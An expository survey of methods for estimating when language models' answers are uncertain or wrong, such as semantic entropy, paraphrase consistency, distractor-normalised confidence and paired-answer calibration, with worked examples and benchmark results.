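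In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, however, semantic entropy did worse than plain sequence probability. Answer length may partly explain this. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, whose wording varies a lot. The wording of a short answer such as "John Quincy Adams" varies less, so grouping answers by meaning removes less variation.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one random sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one try and a similar, wrong one on another. An error that the model repeats in every sample gets an uncertainty score of zero.

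Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's uncertainty score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over its questions. This score predicted false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

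### Answer instability in 2026

When the answer is a number or a letter, software can group answers without judging their meaning. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call the entropy of such final answers "answer instability". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts: 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as listing three colours in a given data format. For each of the 520 pairs of prompt and model, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and graded the most common one.

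| Five sampled answers | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

A score that recorded only whether all five answers agreed would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on these figures. With the full entropy, the AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made only 14 errors, so its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77.

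The results by task are less encouraging. The AUROC was 0.963 on the constraint instructions, but only 0.680 on maths and 0.656 on multiple choice. For the constraint instructions, the software reduced each response to whether it satisfied the constraint, which was also the test of correctness. A system that can run this check doesn't need an uncertainty score, because it can reject the responses that fail. These instructions supplied 30 of the 101 errors, so they also improve the overall figures.

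Arana and colleagues compare answer instability with a version of semantic entropy that groups answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two equivalent on these tasks. They conclude that answer instability performs about as well as semantic entropy without needing a model to compare meanings, but their comparison can't show whether grouping by meaning would help with open-ended answers.

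### Answers missing from the sample

Ten samples can easily miss some of the answers a model would give. The probability that the next answer will have a meaning not yet in the sample is the missing mass, a quantity that *SENECA* (2026) uses to improve entropy estimates from small samples. The classic Good–Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once and n is the number of samples. In the song example, only Disturbed appears once, so the estimate is 1/10. The idea is that if many meanings have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

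Plain semantic entropy treats the observed shares as the complete distribution, so it tends to be too low. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) examine a correction from ecology, where the same problem arises with species that a survey has missed. It first shrinks each share to make room for the missing mass, giving q = (1 − f₁/n) × p, and then computes

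H = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The divisor is the chance that an answer with probability q appears at least once in n samples. For Disturbed, q is 0.09 and the divisor is 0.61. Dividing by it increases this answer's contribution to account for equally rare answers that the sample missed. The correction raises the entropy estimate for the song from 0.898 to 1.06 nats.

The correction fails when all the answers differ, because the estimated missing mass is then 1 and every q is zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine the Good–Turing estimate with one based on how similar the answers are. They tested five open models with up to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, using the entropy of 100 samples as the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error with ten samples was 1.68 for plain semantic entropy, 1.06 for the ecological correction and 0.80 for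 the combined version. The combined version had the smallest error in all 20 comparisons.

A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily predict errors better, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, the combined version ranked errors better than other forms of semantic entropy, but estimating how many different meanings the model could produce worked even better.

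Other corrections are also meant to reduce the number of samples needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to consider many possible distributions of meanings instead of relying on the observed share of each meaning. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) reports that its correction helps most with very few samples.

If the interface returns token probabilities, the system can directly calculate the total probability of the answers missing from the sample. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives the example of a question about where the Sistine Chapel is. The model begins its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The answer "vatican" therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48,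 and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If these are the only answers in the sample, the missing answers have a total probability of 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.2.

The calculation has to include the probability of stopping. Without it, "vatican" would get 0.8, which already includes the probability of "vatican city", and the total would exceed 1 once the software added the longer answer's probability. Length normalisation would also distort the total.

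On 500 TriviaQA questions with Falcon-40B, this leftover probability predicted errors about as well as entropy computed without grouping. It also worked with a single sample, where semantic entropy is always zero because there is only one group. But with a single sample the score is 1 minus the answer's sequence probability, so it ranks answers the same way sequence probability does. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out that the score ignores uncertainty between observed answers. A model that gave 1883 and 1890 a probability of 0.5 each would score zero once both were sampled. The leftover probability also includes unseen wordings of answers whose meaning is already in the sample, so it can be high even when nearly all the probability is on one meaning.

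### Disagreement that comes from the question

Even a perfect estimate of the entropy wouldn't explain why the answers about the song differ. Simon & Garfunkel recorded their song in the 1960s, and Dami Im sang a different song with the same title at the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest. A model that knows both songs might split its answers between the two artists because the user didn't say which song they meant. A model that knows little about either could produce the same split by guessing. The system should ask the user for clarification in the first case, but a search would be more useful in the second. (Disturbed is a wrong answer in both cases, since the band recorded a cover.)

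Shi and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by asking the model several times to list every plausible answer and counting how often each answer appears. If the model has learned about both songs, nearly all of ten lists might include both artists, and only one might include Disturbed. The names are more likely to change from list to list when the model is guessing. The software computes the entropy several times, raising the cutoff for dropping rare answers each time. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether the question is ambiguous. To train the classifier, the software recombines six labelled examples into hundreds of cases.

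The table gives the share of questions that each method classified correctly as ambiguous or unambiguous, using Llama-2-70B on three question sets. Random guessing gets about half right.

| Method | ASQA (general knowledge) | PACIFIC (finance) | Abg-CoQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if the question is ambiguous | 48.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Entropy above a threshold | 61.6% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
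| Random forest | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |

The entropy threshold often flags clear questions as ambiguous because the model's wrong answers raise the entropy. This happened with a question about who sang "Climb Ev'ry Mountain" in the film *The Sound of Music*, for which the model sometimes named Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song. On ASQA, the threshold wrongly flagged 32.1% of all questions as ambiguous, and the random forest wrongly flagged 25.4%. However, the random forest missed more of the ambiguous questions (10.1% against 7.0%).

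These results probably overstate what a question-only system could achieve, because the models had a passage containing the relevant facts. When Shi and colleagues replaced the ideal passage for ASQA with three passages found by search, the random forest's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.6%. It still identified 95% of the ambiguous questions, but mainly because it classified most questions as ambiguous. Without a passage, a model may lack the information that a second song exists. It may also list the same two dates every time because it is uncertain which one is correct, and that would look like ambiguity.

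*Semantic Volume* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) uses the same measure of spread to detect gaps in a model's knowledge and ambiguity in a question, but in separate tests. The software turns each text into a vector of length 1 and computes the volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors at an angle θ, the squared volume is sin²θ, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues measured the spread of 20 sampled answers to detect gaps in knowledge and the spread of 20 rewordings of the question to detect ambiguity.

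The measure detected gaps in knowledge much better than it detected ambiguity. With Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy. Its accuracy in detecting ambiguity was only 58.0% on one set of questions and 55.7% on another, where half of the questions were ambiguous. That was still better than the other methods compared, which included asking ChatGPT in several ways on both sets. The tests don't show whether the measure can identify why answers to a particular question disagree, because the ambiguous questions and the wrong answers came from different datasets.

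### One toss and two tosses

Counting answers can't separate the two causes, for a mathematical reason. A fair coin and a coin that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which way, both have a 50% chance of heads on a single toss. The fair coin is like a question with two equally acceptable answers, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. The other coin is like a question with one right answer that the model doesn't know, so its uncertainty is epistemic. Two tosses of the same coin reveal the difference, because only the fair coin can give two different results.

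| Coin | Heads on one toss | Two heads | Two tails | One of each | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always lands the same unknown way | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The covariance measures how much the tosses depend on each other, given what the observer knows:

covariance = P(two heads) − P(heads)².

The covariance is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the fair coin, since seeing the first toss doesn't help predict the second. For the other coin it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, since the second toss always matches the first. The covariance also equals the variance of the coin's true probability of heads, given what the observer knows. The fair coin's probability is known to be 1/2, so its variance is 0. The other coin's probability is either 0 or 1, both of which are 1/2 away from the average, so its variance is 1/4.

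Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, write the general rule for questions with two possible answers. Let f be the true probability of one answer and m its average over the questions that the model can't tell apart. Then

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance is the epistemic part. The total is 1/4 for both coins, but it is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the other. A model that reports only m can't distinguish the two coins, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

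### Learning from pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument about two tosses into a way to train a model. Each training question comes with two independent answers, for example from two experts. The model learns to predict the first answer, and to predict the second after seeing the first. If its predictions already match how experts answer the question, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. Otherwise, it can improve that prediction by copying from the first answer, which the paper calls cheating.

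"Experts Don't Cheat: Learning What You Don't Know By Predicting Pairs" defines second-order calibration to describe what a model that predicts pairs of answers can achieve. Ordinary calibration requires the model's probability for an answer to equal the average true probability over all the questions the model can't tell apart. Second-order calibration also requires the model to report correctly how the true probabilities vary and covary over those questions. The paper proves that a model that is calibrated when it predicts pairs of answers is also second-order calibrated when it predicts single ones. The converse also holds, because every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

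In practice, the software computes two probabilities for an answer y. One is p(y), the probability that an expert gives y. The other is p(y | y), the probability that a second expert gives y when the first one has. The epistemic variance is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

Suppose the model gives Simon & Garfunkel a probability of 0.6. If the probability stays at 0.6 after the model is given one expert answer naming the duo, V is 0. That answer adds no information about how other experts would answer, and the uncertainty comes from their disagreement about which song the question means. If the probability rises to 1, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model then predicts that experts would agree with each other, and its uncertainty is about which artist they would name.

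Dividing p(y) by p(y | y) gives a confidence score, which is 1 in the case where experts disagree and 0.6 where they agree. Johnson and colleagues prove that the share of responses the experts would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence score. If every response had a score of 0.6, at most 40% could be such errors.

The result makes no assumption about how often experts disagree or what form their answers take, but it does have several conditions:

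- The model must be calibrated over pairs of answers, which is hard to achieve when the answers are free text.
- Both answers in a pair must be independent draws from the true process, given the question.
- New questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions.
- The system may choose its response, or decide not to respond, only on the basis of the model's predictions about pairs.

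Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Its measure of error is also relative to the people who supplied the answers, so a misconception they share doesn't count as an error.

Johnson and colleagues' experiments were small. On images each labelled by more than 50 people, their best model's error in the epistemic variance was 0.009, compared with 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks. They also trained a language model with 19 million parameters on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model answered that the digit is spelled "S E V E N". Showing it that statement as the first answer made it about ten times as likely to give it again, so its confidence score was only 0.09.

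Compared with ranking by token probability or by agreement among samples, ranking the model's statements about π by this score left a similar or lower share of false ones. But some scores were above 1, which can't happen if the model is calibrated, and a few were above 10,000. The largest language-style model in the study had 85 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a general assistant.

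The main obstacle is that a typical question set gives only one reference answer for each question, and copying that answer does not provide a second independent one. If developers could collect a second independent answer for some questions, they could check and correct an existing model's estimates. Ciosek and colleagues show how to do this for questions with two possible answers, after adding a little random noise to the model's scores. The error of their check shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions with paired answers, so halving the error takes about four times as many of these questions.

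### Why sampling the model twice is not enough

It may seem that a system could get its pairs by asking the deployed model the same question twice. But those answers are draws from the model's own distribution, and the pairs have to come from the process that the model is trying to predict. If the model's parameters and the question are fixed, and each answer comes from a new conversation, the answers are independent:

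P(y₁ and y₂) = p(y₁) × p(y₂).

Repeated answers to the same question are sampled independently, so their covariance is zero whatever the model knows. Suppose a model has to predict tosses of a coin that always lands on the same side, but doesn't know which side. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, so two sampled answers will differ half of the time, while two tosses of the real coin would always match. The model's answers have the same pattern as tosses of a fair coin, although its uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

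More samples don't solve the problem. A thousand answers about "Sound of Silence" would give a more precise estimate of how often the model names each artist, and would reveal some rarer answers. But they would not show whether the answers reflect information about both songs or guesses, because either could produce the same frequencies.

The answers become dependent if the model sees its first answer before giving the second. But the theorem's interpretation of this change holds only if the model has trained on real pairs. A model may repeat an answer just because it is already in the conversation, much as models adopt false claims added to a prompt.

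The limit applies to the frequencies of answers to one fixed question. A system can get other evidence by reading the model's hidden states or by changing the input, for example by rewording the question.

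## Rewording the question and testing the model with its own alternative answers

Repeating a question doesn't change the model's distribution of answers, but changing the question can. A system that has only the user's question can reword it and check whether the answer stays the same. It can also have the model write alternative answers and test whether the model accepts those too. Like an adversarial prompt, both methods test whether the model keeps its answer when challenged, but neither requires knowing the correct answer.

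### Wrong on one wording and right on another

When asked which film marked Brad Pitt's debut as the primary protagonist, Llama-3-70B names *Thelma & Louise*. When asked how the film with Pitt's first leading role influenced Gothic horror, it correctly names *The Dark Side of the Sun*. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that a model can give a confident wrong answer to a question and still have the right answer stored. If the model answered *Thelma & Louise* all ten times it was asked the first question, semantic entropy would be zero.

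Rewording a question can also cause an error. When Feng and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how Shanghai's city flower reflects the city's ties to the Yangtze River Delta, it named the white peony, which grows in that region, although the city flower is a magnolia.

Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, compares answers to several questions that all depend on the same fact:

1. The model lists different perspectives on the user's question, such as tourism or history, and writes new questions from each. A new question must require the original fact but not reveal it. The system keeps five questions: the user's own, one paraphrase and three from different perspectives.
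2. The model answers each question in a separate conversation. The software extracts from each reply the answer to the user's question.
3. Where two conversations disagree, the software shows the model the other conversation's question and answer, and asks for its actual answer to the user's question. This continues until all five agree, until no answer has changed for two rounds, or until a limit on rounds.
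4. The software weights each conversation's final answer and computes the entropy. The weight is proportional to R − r + 1, where R is the number of rounds and r is the number in which that conversation changed its answer.

Suppose there are three rounds. In three conversations, the model answers "magnolia" throughout, so each has a weight of 4. In a fourth, it switches to "magnolia" once, so the weight is 3. In a fifth, it changes its answer twice and ends on "peony", so the weight is 2. Magnolia gets 15/17 of the weight, or 0.88, and the entropy is 0.36. If the conversations were weighted equally, the entropy would be 0.50. In the stricter of two versions, the system declines to answer if the entropy exceeds 0.673, the value for an equally weighted 3–2 split.

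The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of semantic entropy from five repeats of the user's question.

| Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet, repeats | Claude 3 Sonnet, varied questions | Llama-3-70B, repeats | Llama-3-70B, varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subjects | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| Obscure subjects | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| FreshQA (general facts) | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
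| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| FalseQA (false assumptions) | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The gains are consistent, but DiverseAgentEntropy makes about 25 calls to the model, while the repeats for semantic entropy take five. Feng and colleagues did not test semantic entropy with as many calls. On FalseQA, P(True) did about as well as DiverseAgentEntropy for Claude (0.800) and better for Llama (0.698), with a small fraction of the computation.

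Paraphrasing the question added little by itself. When Claude answered five paraphrases and the system took a majority vote, the system declined 14.9% of the questions and got 81.5% of the rest right. Five repeats of the original wording did about as well, with 12.9% declined and 82.3% of the rest right. Asking questions from different perspectives raised accuracy to 85.8%, but the system declined 34.2% of the questions. Sharing answers between the conversations lowered the share declined to 21.6% and raised accuracy to 88.3%.

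Part of that improvement comes from better answers, because the exchange can change the system's final answer. For Llama, the exchange fully corrected 27.0% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.9% of right ones.

Feng and colleagues also found that 19.1% of the initial answers were wrong on questions where all five conversations ended with the right answer. They take the final agreement as evidence that the model had the knowledge from the start. But in some conversations the model may have adopted an answer it was shown, as models often do with text in a prompt.

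On 50 questions that the models definitely could not answer, 54% of the conversations ended in "I don't know" and disagreement continued in 36%. In the remaining 10%, all five settled on the same wrong answer, so the entropy fell to zero and no longer reflected their earlier disagreement.

### Inv-Entropy

DiverseAgentEntropy treats all its questions the same at the start, although some are further from the user's question than others. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) converts these distances into probabilities.

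They start from the premise that equivalent questions have the same correct answer, so any variation in the model's answers to them must come from the model. They prove a version of this for a simplified case in which the question is a point in space and the answer is a single number. For small changes to the question that don't change the true answer, the variance of the model's answer is proportional to sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the directions in which the true answer and the model's answer change fastest.

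The same formula does not capture consistent errors. If the model's answer were always exactly ten years too late, the two directions would coincide and the variance would be zero.

For real text, ChatGPT writes nine rewordings and the model answers all ten questions. Another model scores the similarity of every pair of questions and every pair of answers from 0 to 1. The software arranges the scores in two grids and divides each row by its total, so that the row adds up to 1. Writing A for the grid of answers and Q for the grid of questions,

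P(question i | answer j) = Σ A(j, k) × Q(k, i),

where the sum runs over all ten positions k. This is the probability of a two-step walk. It starts at answer j, moves to a similar answer k, and then moves from the question behind k to a similar question i. The uncertainty score uses the probability of ending at the question that produced the starting answer:

score = −Σ P(question i | answer i) × ln P(question i | answer i).

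Suppose every pair of questions has a similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, the walk ends at each question with probability 0.1, and the score is 2.30. If no two answers have anything in common, the walk stays at its starting answer in the first step. It then ends at the matching question with probability 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 0.122, and the score rises to 2.57.

The score can't detect disagreement if the similarity measure treats all the questions as identical. If every similarity is 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. If the similarity between questions is 0.5, the score can range from 2.30 to 3.10. More varied rewordings therefore make disagreement easier to see.

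Song and colleagues also ask each question several times and average the score over random selections from the answers, to capture the variation from sampling. On five question sets with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy had AUROCs from 0.695 to 0.788, while the best existing method on each set had between 0.648 and 0.734. The uncertainty in each figure is around 0.05, so only the lead on MMLU (0.780 against 0.648) is clear. Without repeated sampling, Inv-Entropy's AUROC on MMLU fell to 0.604.

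Kernel language entropy, one of the rival methods, had AUROCs between 0.333 and 0.360 on all five sets. Reversing the sign of its scores would have raised these to between 0.64 and 0.67, so the comparison may have used the wrong sign. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as semantic entropy.

### When rewording changes the question

Song and colleagues also vary questions with a program that replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes words, and recombines pieces of the results. These questions gave higher AUROCs than ChatGPT's paraphrases, but the edits can also change what a question asks. Deleting "railway" from "When did the Forth railway bridge open?" leaves a question that could refer to any of three bridges. A model that answers 1890 to the original and 1964 to the shorter version could be right both times, yet the system would count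 the difference as uncertainty. Weighting by similarity does little to prevent this because the questions differ by only one word.

Feng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B check 500 of the questions used with each model. About 95% still required the original fact. One faulty question was about the role of the respiratory system in the progression of AIDS, when the user had asked whether AIDS is a deadly respiratory disease. The 25 faulty questions in Claude's sample came from 100 sets of five, so up to a quarter of the sets may have contained one.

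Even a faithful paraphrase can shift a model's confidence, but studies disagree on how much. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial shifts, even with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), paraphrases that preserved the information stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one run and 100% in another. That test covered only 24 scenarios, and reordering the evidence did affect the results.

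Xin and colleagues treat the effect of wording as noise. To remove it, they train a small predictor on the model's hidden states and combine its predictions across paraphrases. Inv-Entropy treats the same effect as a sign of uncertainty. The better approach depends on how much a model's answers vary with wording when it has learned the fact well. A system should therefore measure this variation on familiar questions before interpreting a change in answer as doubt.

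### Beginning the answer with an expression of doubt

A cheaper test leaves the question alone and changes how the answer begins. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, first have the model answer normally. They then repeat the question and begin the answer with "I am not sure but it could be", leaving the model to complete the sentence. A separate entailment model compares the two answers and produces

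score = logit(contradiction) − logit(entailment).

A high score means the answers conflict. The test needs only one extra answer, but the system must be able to write the opening words of the model's reply, which not every chat service allows.

The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same, according to human annotators, on about 1,000 questions from each of two sets. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, while NQ-open contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

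| Opening words | HotpotQA, right answers | HotpotQA, wrong answers | NQ-open, right answers | NQ-open, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 87.5% | 45.2% | 90.3% | 43.3% |
| "It must be" | 82.8% | 32.9% | 88.9% | 40.9% |

Right answers were about twice as likely as wrong ones to stay the same. The expression of doubt was not essential, since opening with "It must be" separated right from wrong answers at least as well. The test seems to work because any unusual opening can change an answer in which the model has low confidence.

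On the full NQ-open set of 3,610 questions, the expression of doubt had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.680 for the probability of the original answer and 0.638 for semantic entropy. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.727, slightly below the 0.739 for answer probability, and "It must be" did best with 0.746. A developer with access to token probabilities would therefore have gained some accuracy in estimating uncertainty on NQ-open but very little on HotpotQA.

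Many wrong answers did not change. The model got 54% of the NQ-open questions in the smaller sample right, so at the rates in the table, about 29% of the answers that stayed the same after the expression of doubt would still be wrong. Joo and colleagues looked for another sign of these errors, but the change in the answer's probability was mostly useless, with AUROCs around 0.5.

The entailment model also makes mistakes. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, the language model first answered "Rachel, NV" and then, after the expression of doubt, "Las Vegas, Nevada". The entailment model classified these answers as agreeing.

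All these results come from text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Newer models have had much more training in how to respond to users and may handle a hedged opening differently, so the gap between right and wrong answers could be larger or smaller in a 2026 model.

### Making the model judge its own rival answers

Jawad and Caragea's misleading prompts assert an alternative label, invite the model to consider one, or alter the text that the model has to classify. For an open question, such as what year a person was born, the model has to generate the alternative answers itself.

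*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses the model's own alternative answers to correct its stated confidence. The paper argues that models are suggestible, meaning that a model can become more confident in a claim simply because it appears in the prompt. The effect should be strongest when the model has learned little about the subject.

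They give the example of Kang Ji-hwan, a person the model has little information about. Asked whether he was born in 1980, the model might say it is 60% confident. Asked in a separate conversation about 1990, it might also say 60%. Both claims can't be true, so a total of 120% is impossible. Dividing by the total gives

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5.

The correction assumes that stated confidence equals an underlying confidence multiplied by a factor β, which is the same for every possible answer to a question. The underlying confidences in all the answers must add up to 1, so the stated ones add up to β. Dividing each stated confidence by this sum recovers the underlying value. In practice, β probably varies, since a famous wrong answer may be easier to accept than an obscure one.

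Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this idea by adding up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten possible answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, as expected from suggestibility. But it was close to zero for some wrong answers, so the model was not equally suggestible on every question it got wrong.

### DINCo step by step

The full method, DINCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), begins by generating distractors. If token probabilities are available, it uses beam search, which finds different answers efficiently by keeping several of the most probable partial answers at each token. It asks the model to list candidate answers when only the text output is available.

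The model then judges each claim in a separate conversation. Its confidence in each claim can be a stated percentage or P(True). If the model saw all the claims together, it could adjust the percentages to add up to 100, which would hide the inconsistency the method is meant to detect.

Some distractors repeat each other or are compatible with the original answer. An entailment model with 184 million parameters assigns each distractor c two weights:

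- unique(c) is 1 divided by the number of distractors that imply c, including c itself.
- contra(c) is the probability that c and the original answer contradict each other, averaged over the two orders in which the entailment model can read them.

Both are continuous in practice, because the entailment model returns probabilities. If f is the model's confidence and a is its original answer, then

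β = max(1, f(a) + Σ f(c) × unique(c) × contra(c)),

normalised confidence = f(a) / β,

where the sum runs over the distractors.

Suppose the original answer, 1980, gets a confidence of 0.6. The distractors are "born in 1990" (0.6), "born in the year 1990" (0.6) and "born in the 1980s" (0.8). The two versions of 1990 imply each other, so each has a unique weight of 1/2. The claim about the 1980s is compatible with 1980, so its contra weight is 0. The weighted total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.2, and the normalised confidence is again 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Without the weights, the total would be 2.6 and the normalised confidence would fall to 0.23.

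The rule divides by the total confidence or by 1, whichever is larger, so the correction can't raise confidence. If the original answer got 0.6 and the only distractor got 0.1, the total would be 0.7, and dividing by it would raise 0.6 to 0.86. The rule divides by 1 instead, which leaves the confidence at 0.6.

Finally, the system averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that match the original. If the normalised confidence is 0.5 and two of five sampled answers are 1980, the result is (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because models often generate one answer but rate another as more likely to be true. For Qwen3-8B, the most probable answer matched the one with the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

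*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a simpler variant that applies a softmax to the scores of the answer and its distractors and uses the result as a training target. This variant omits both the entailment model and the sampled answers.

### What DINCo gains over repeated sampling

Each method in the table had a budget of ten. Self-consistency used ten sampled answers, and DINCo used five sampled answers and five distractors. The small models answered TriviaQA questions, and the two commercial models answered the harder SimpleQA.

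| Model | Calibration error, self-consistency | Calibration error, DINCo | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

For Qwen3-8B, DINCo with ten calls was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100, and it was better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Extra samples don't show whether the model would also accept a rival answer.

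DINCo also produces fewer tied scores. With Qwen3-8B, 99.8% of pairs of answers had different scores, compared with 83.2% for self-consistency with 100 samples and 67.0% for P(True) alone. This gives developers more choice about where to set a threshold.

DINCo relies heavily on the entailment model. Without that model's weights, DINCo's calibration error for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.097 to 0.130 and its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.810. Removing the weights had a larger effect on normalised confidence without the sampled answers, raising its calibration error from 0.171 to 0.358.

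DINCo also worked on biographies, where the system checks each factual claim separately. For Qwen3-8B, its calibration error was 0.076, compared with 0.162 for self-consistency, but the AUROCs were nearly the same (0.767 and 0.771).

For the commercial models, DINCo's advantage is mainly in calibration. The answer's ordinary sequence probability had slightly higher AUROCs than DINCo, at 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text-only version of DINCo was worse than self-consistency at ranking errors, with AUROCs of 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini. Without token probabilities, a system that only needs to find the most doubtful answers would do better to sample repeatedly.

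### Distractors that omit the truth

Suppose Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1977 and that year never appears among the distractors. The correction then gives 1980 and 1990, both false, a confidence of 0.5 each. If 1977 were on the list and also got 60%, the confidence in 1980 would fall to 0.33.

The correction works only if the list contains enough of the claims that the model would accept, though the true answer needn't be among them. If the model accepted any year with 60% confidence, five distractors would reduce the confidence in 1980 to 0.17, and 49 would reduce it to 0.02. A short list can therefore leave too much confidence in a pure guess, especially when the question has many possible answers.

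A different problem arises when the list contains the correct answer but the model rates it as unlikely. If the model gives a popular misconception 95% and the correct answer 2%, the total is below 100%, so its confidence in the misconception stays at 95%.

### The in-context learning test

A model that accepts any year of birth may also repeat whatever year it was just given. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses this copying to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

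They apply the test to single tokens. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many, but a small model may spread its probability widely in both cases. For each of the model's most probable next tokens, the software builds a new prompt from the text with that token added, a document separator, and the original text again. It then measures the entropy of the model's next prediction. The score is the lowest entropy over all the candidates.

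A suggested token should lower the entropy if the model lacks a fact, but make little difference if many continuations are acceptable. This resembles the result about predicting pairs of answers, where an earlier answer is informative only when knowledge is missing. The separator matters because it makes the suggestion look like evidence from another document. In a test with LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, removing the separator lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

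Ahdritz and colleagues first showed that a model can learn this behaviour. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. One bit in each question indicated whether its answer was fixed or drawn at random every time. The model copied suggested answers, even wrong ones, when the question had a fixed answer, and ignored them when the answer was random.

Real text has no such bit, so they used a larger model to supply the labels. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token and a much larger LLaMA model was nearly certain, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic. The test identified these tokens with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for LLaMA 7B's ordinary entropy. The test's AUROC was 0.61 for LLaMA 30B and 0.53 to 0.54 for the Pythia models, which is close to guessing.

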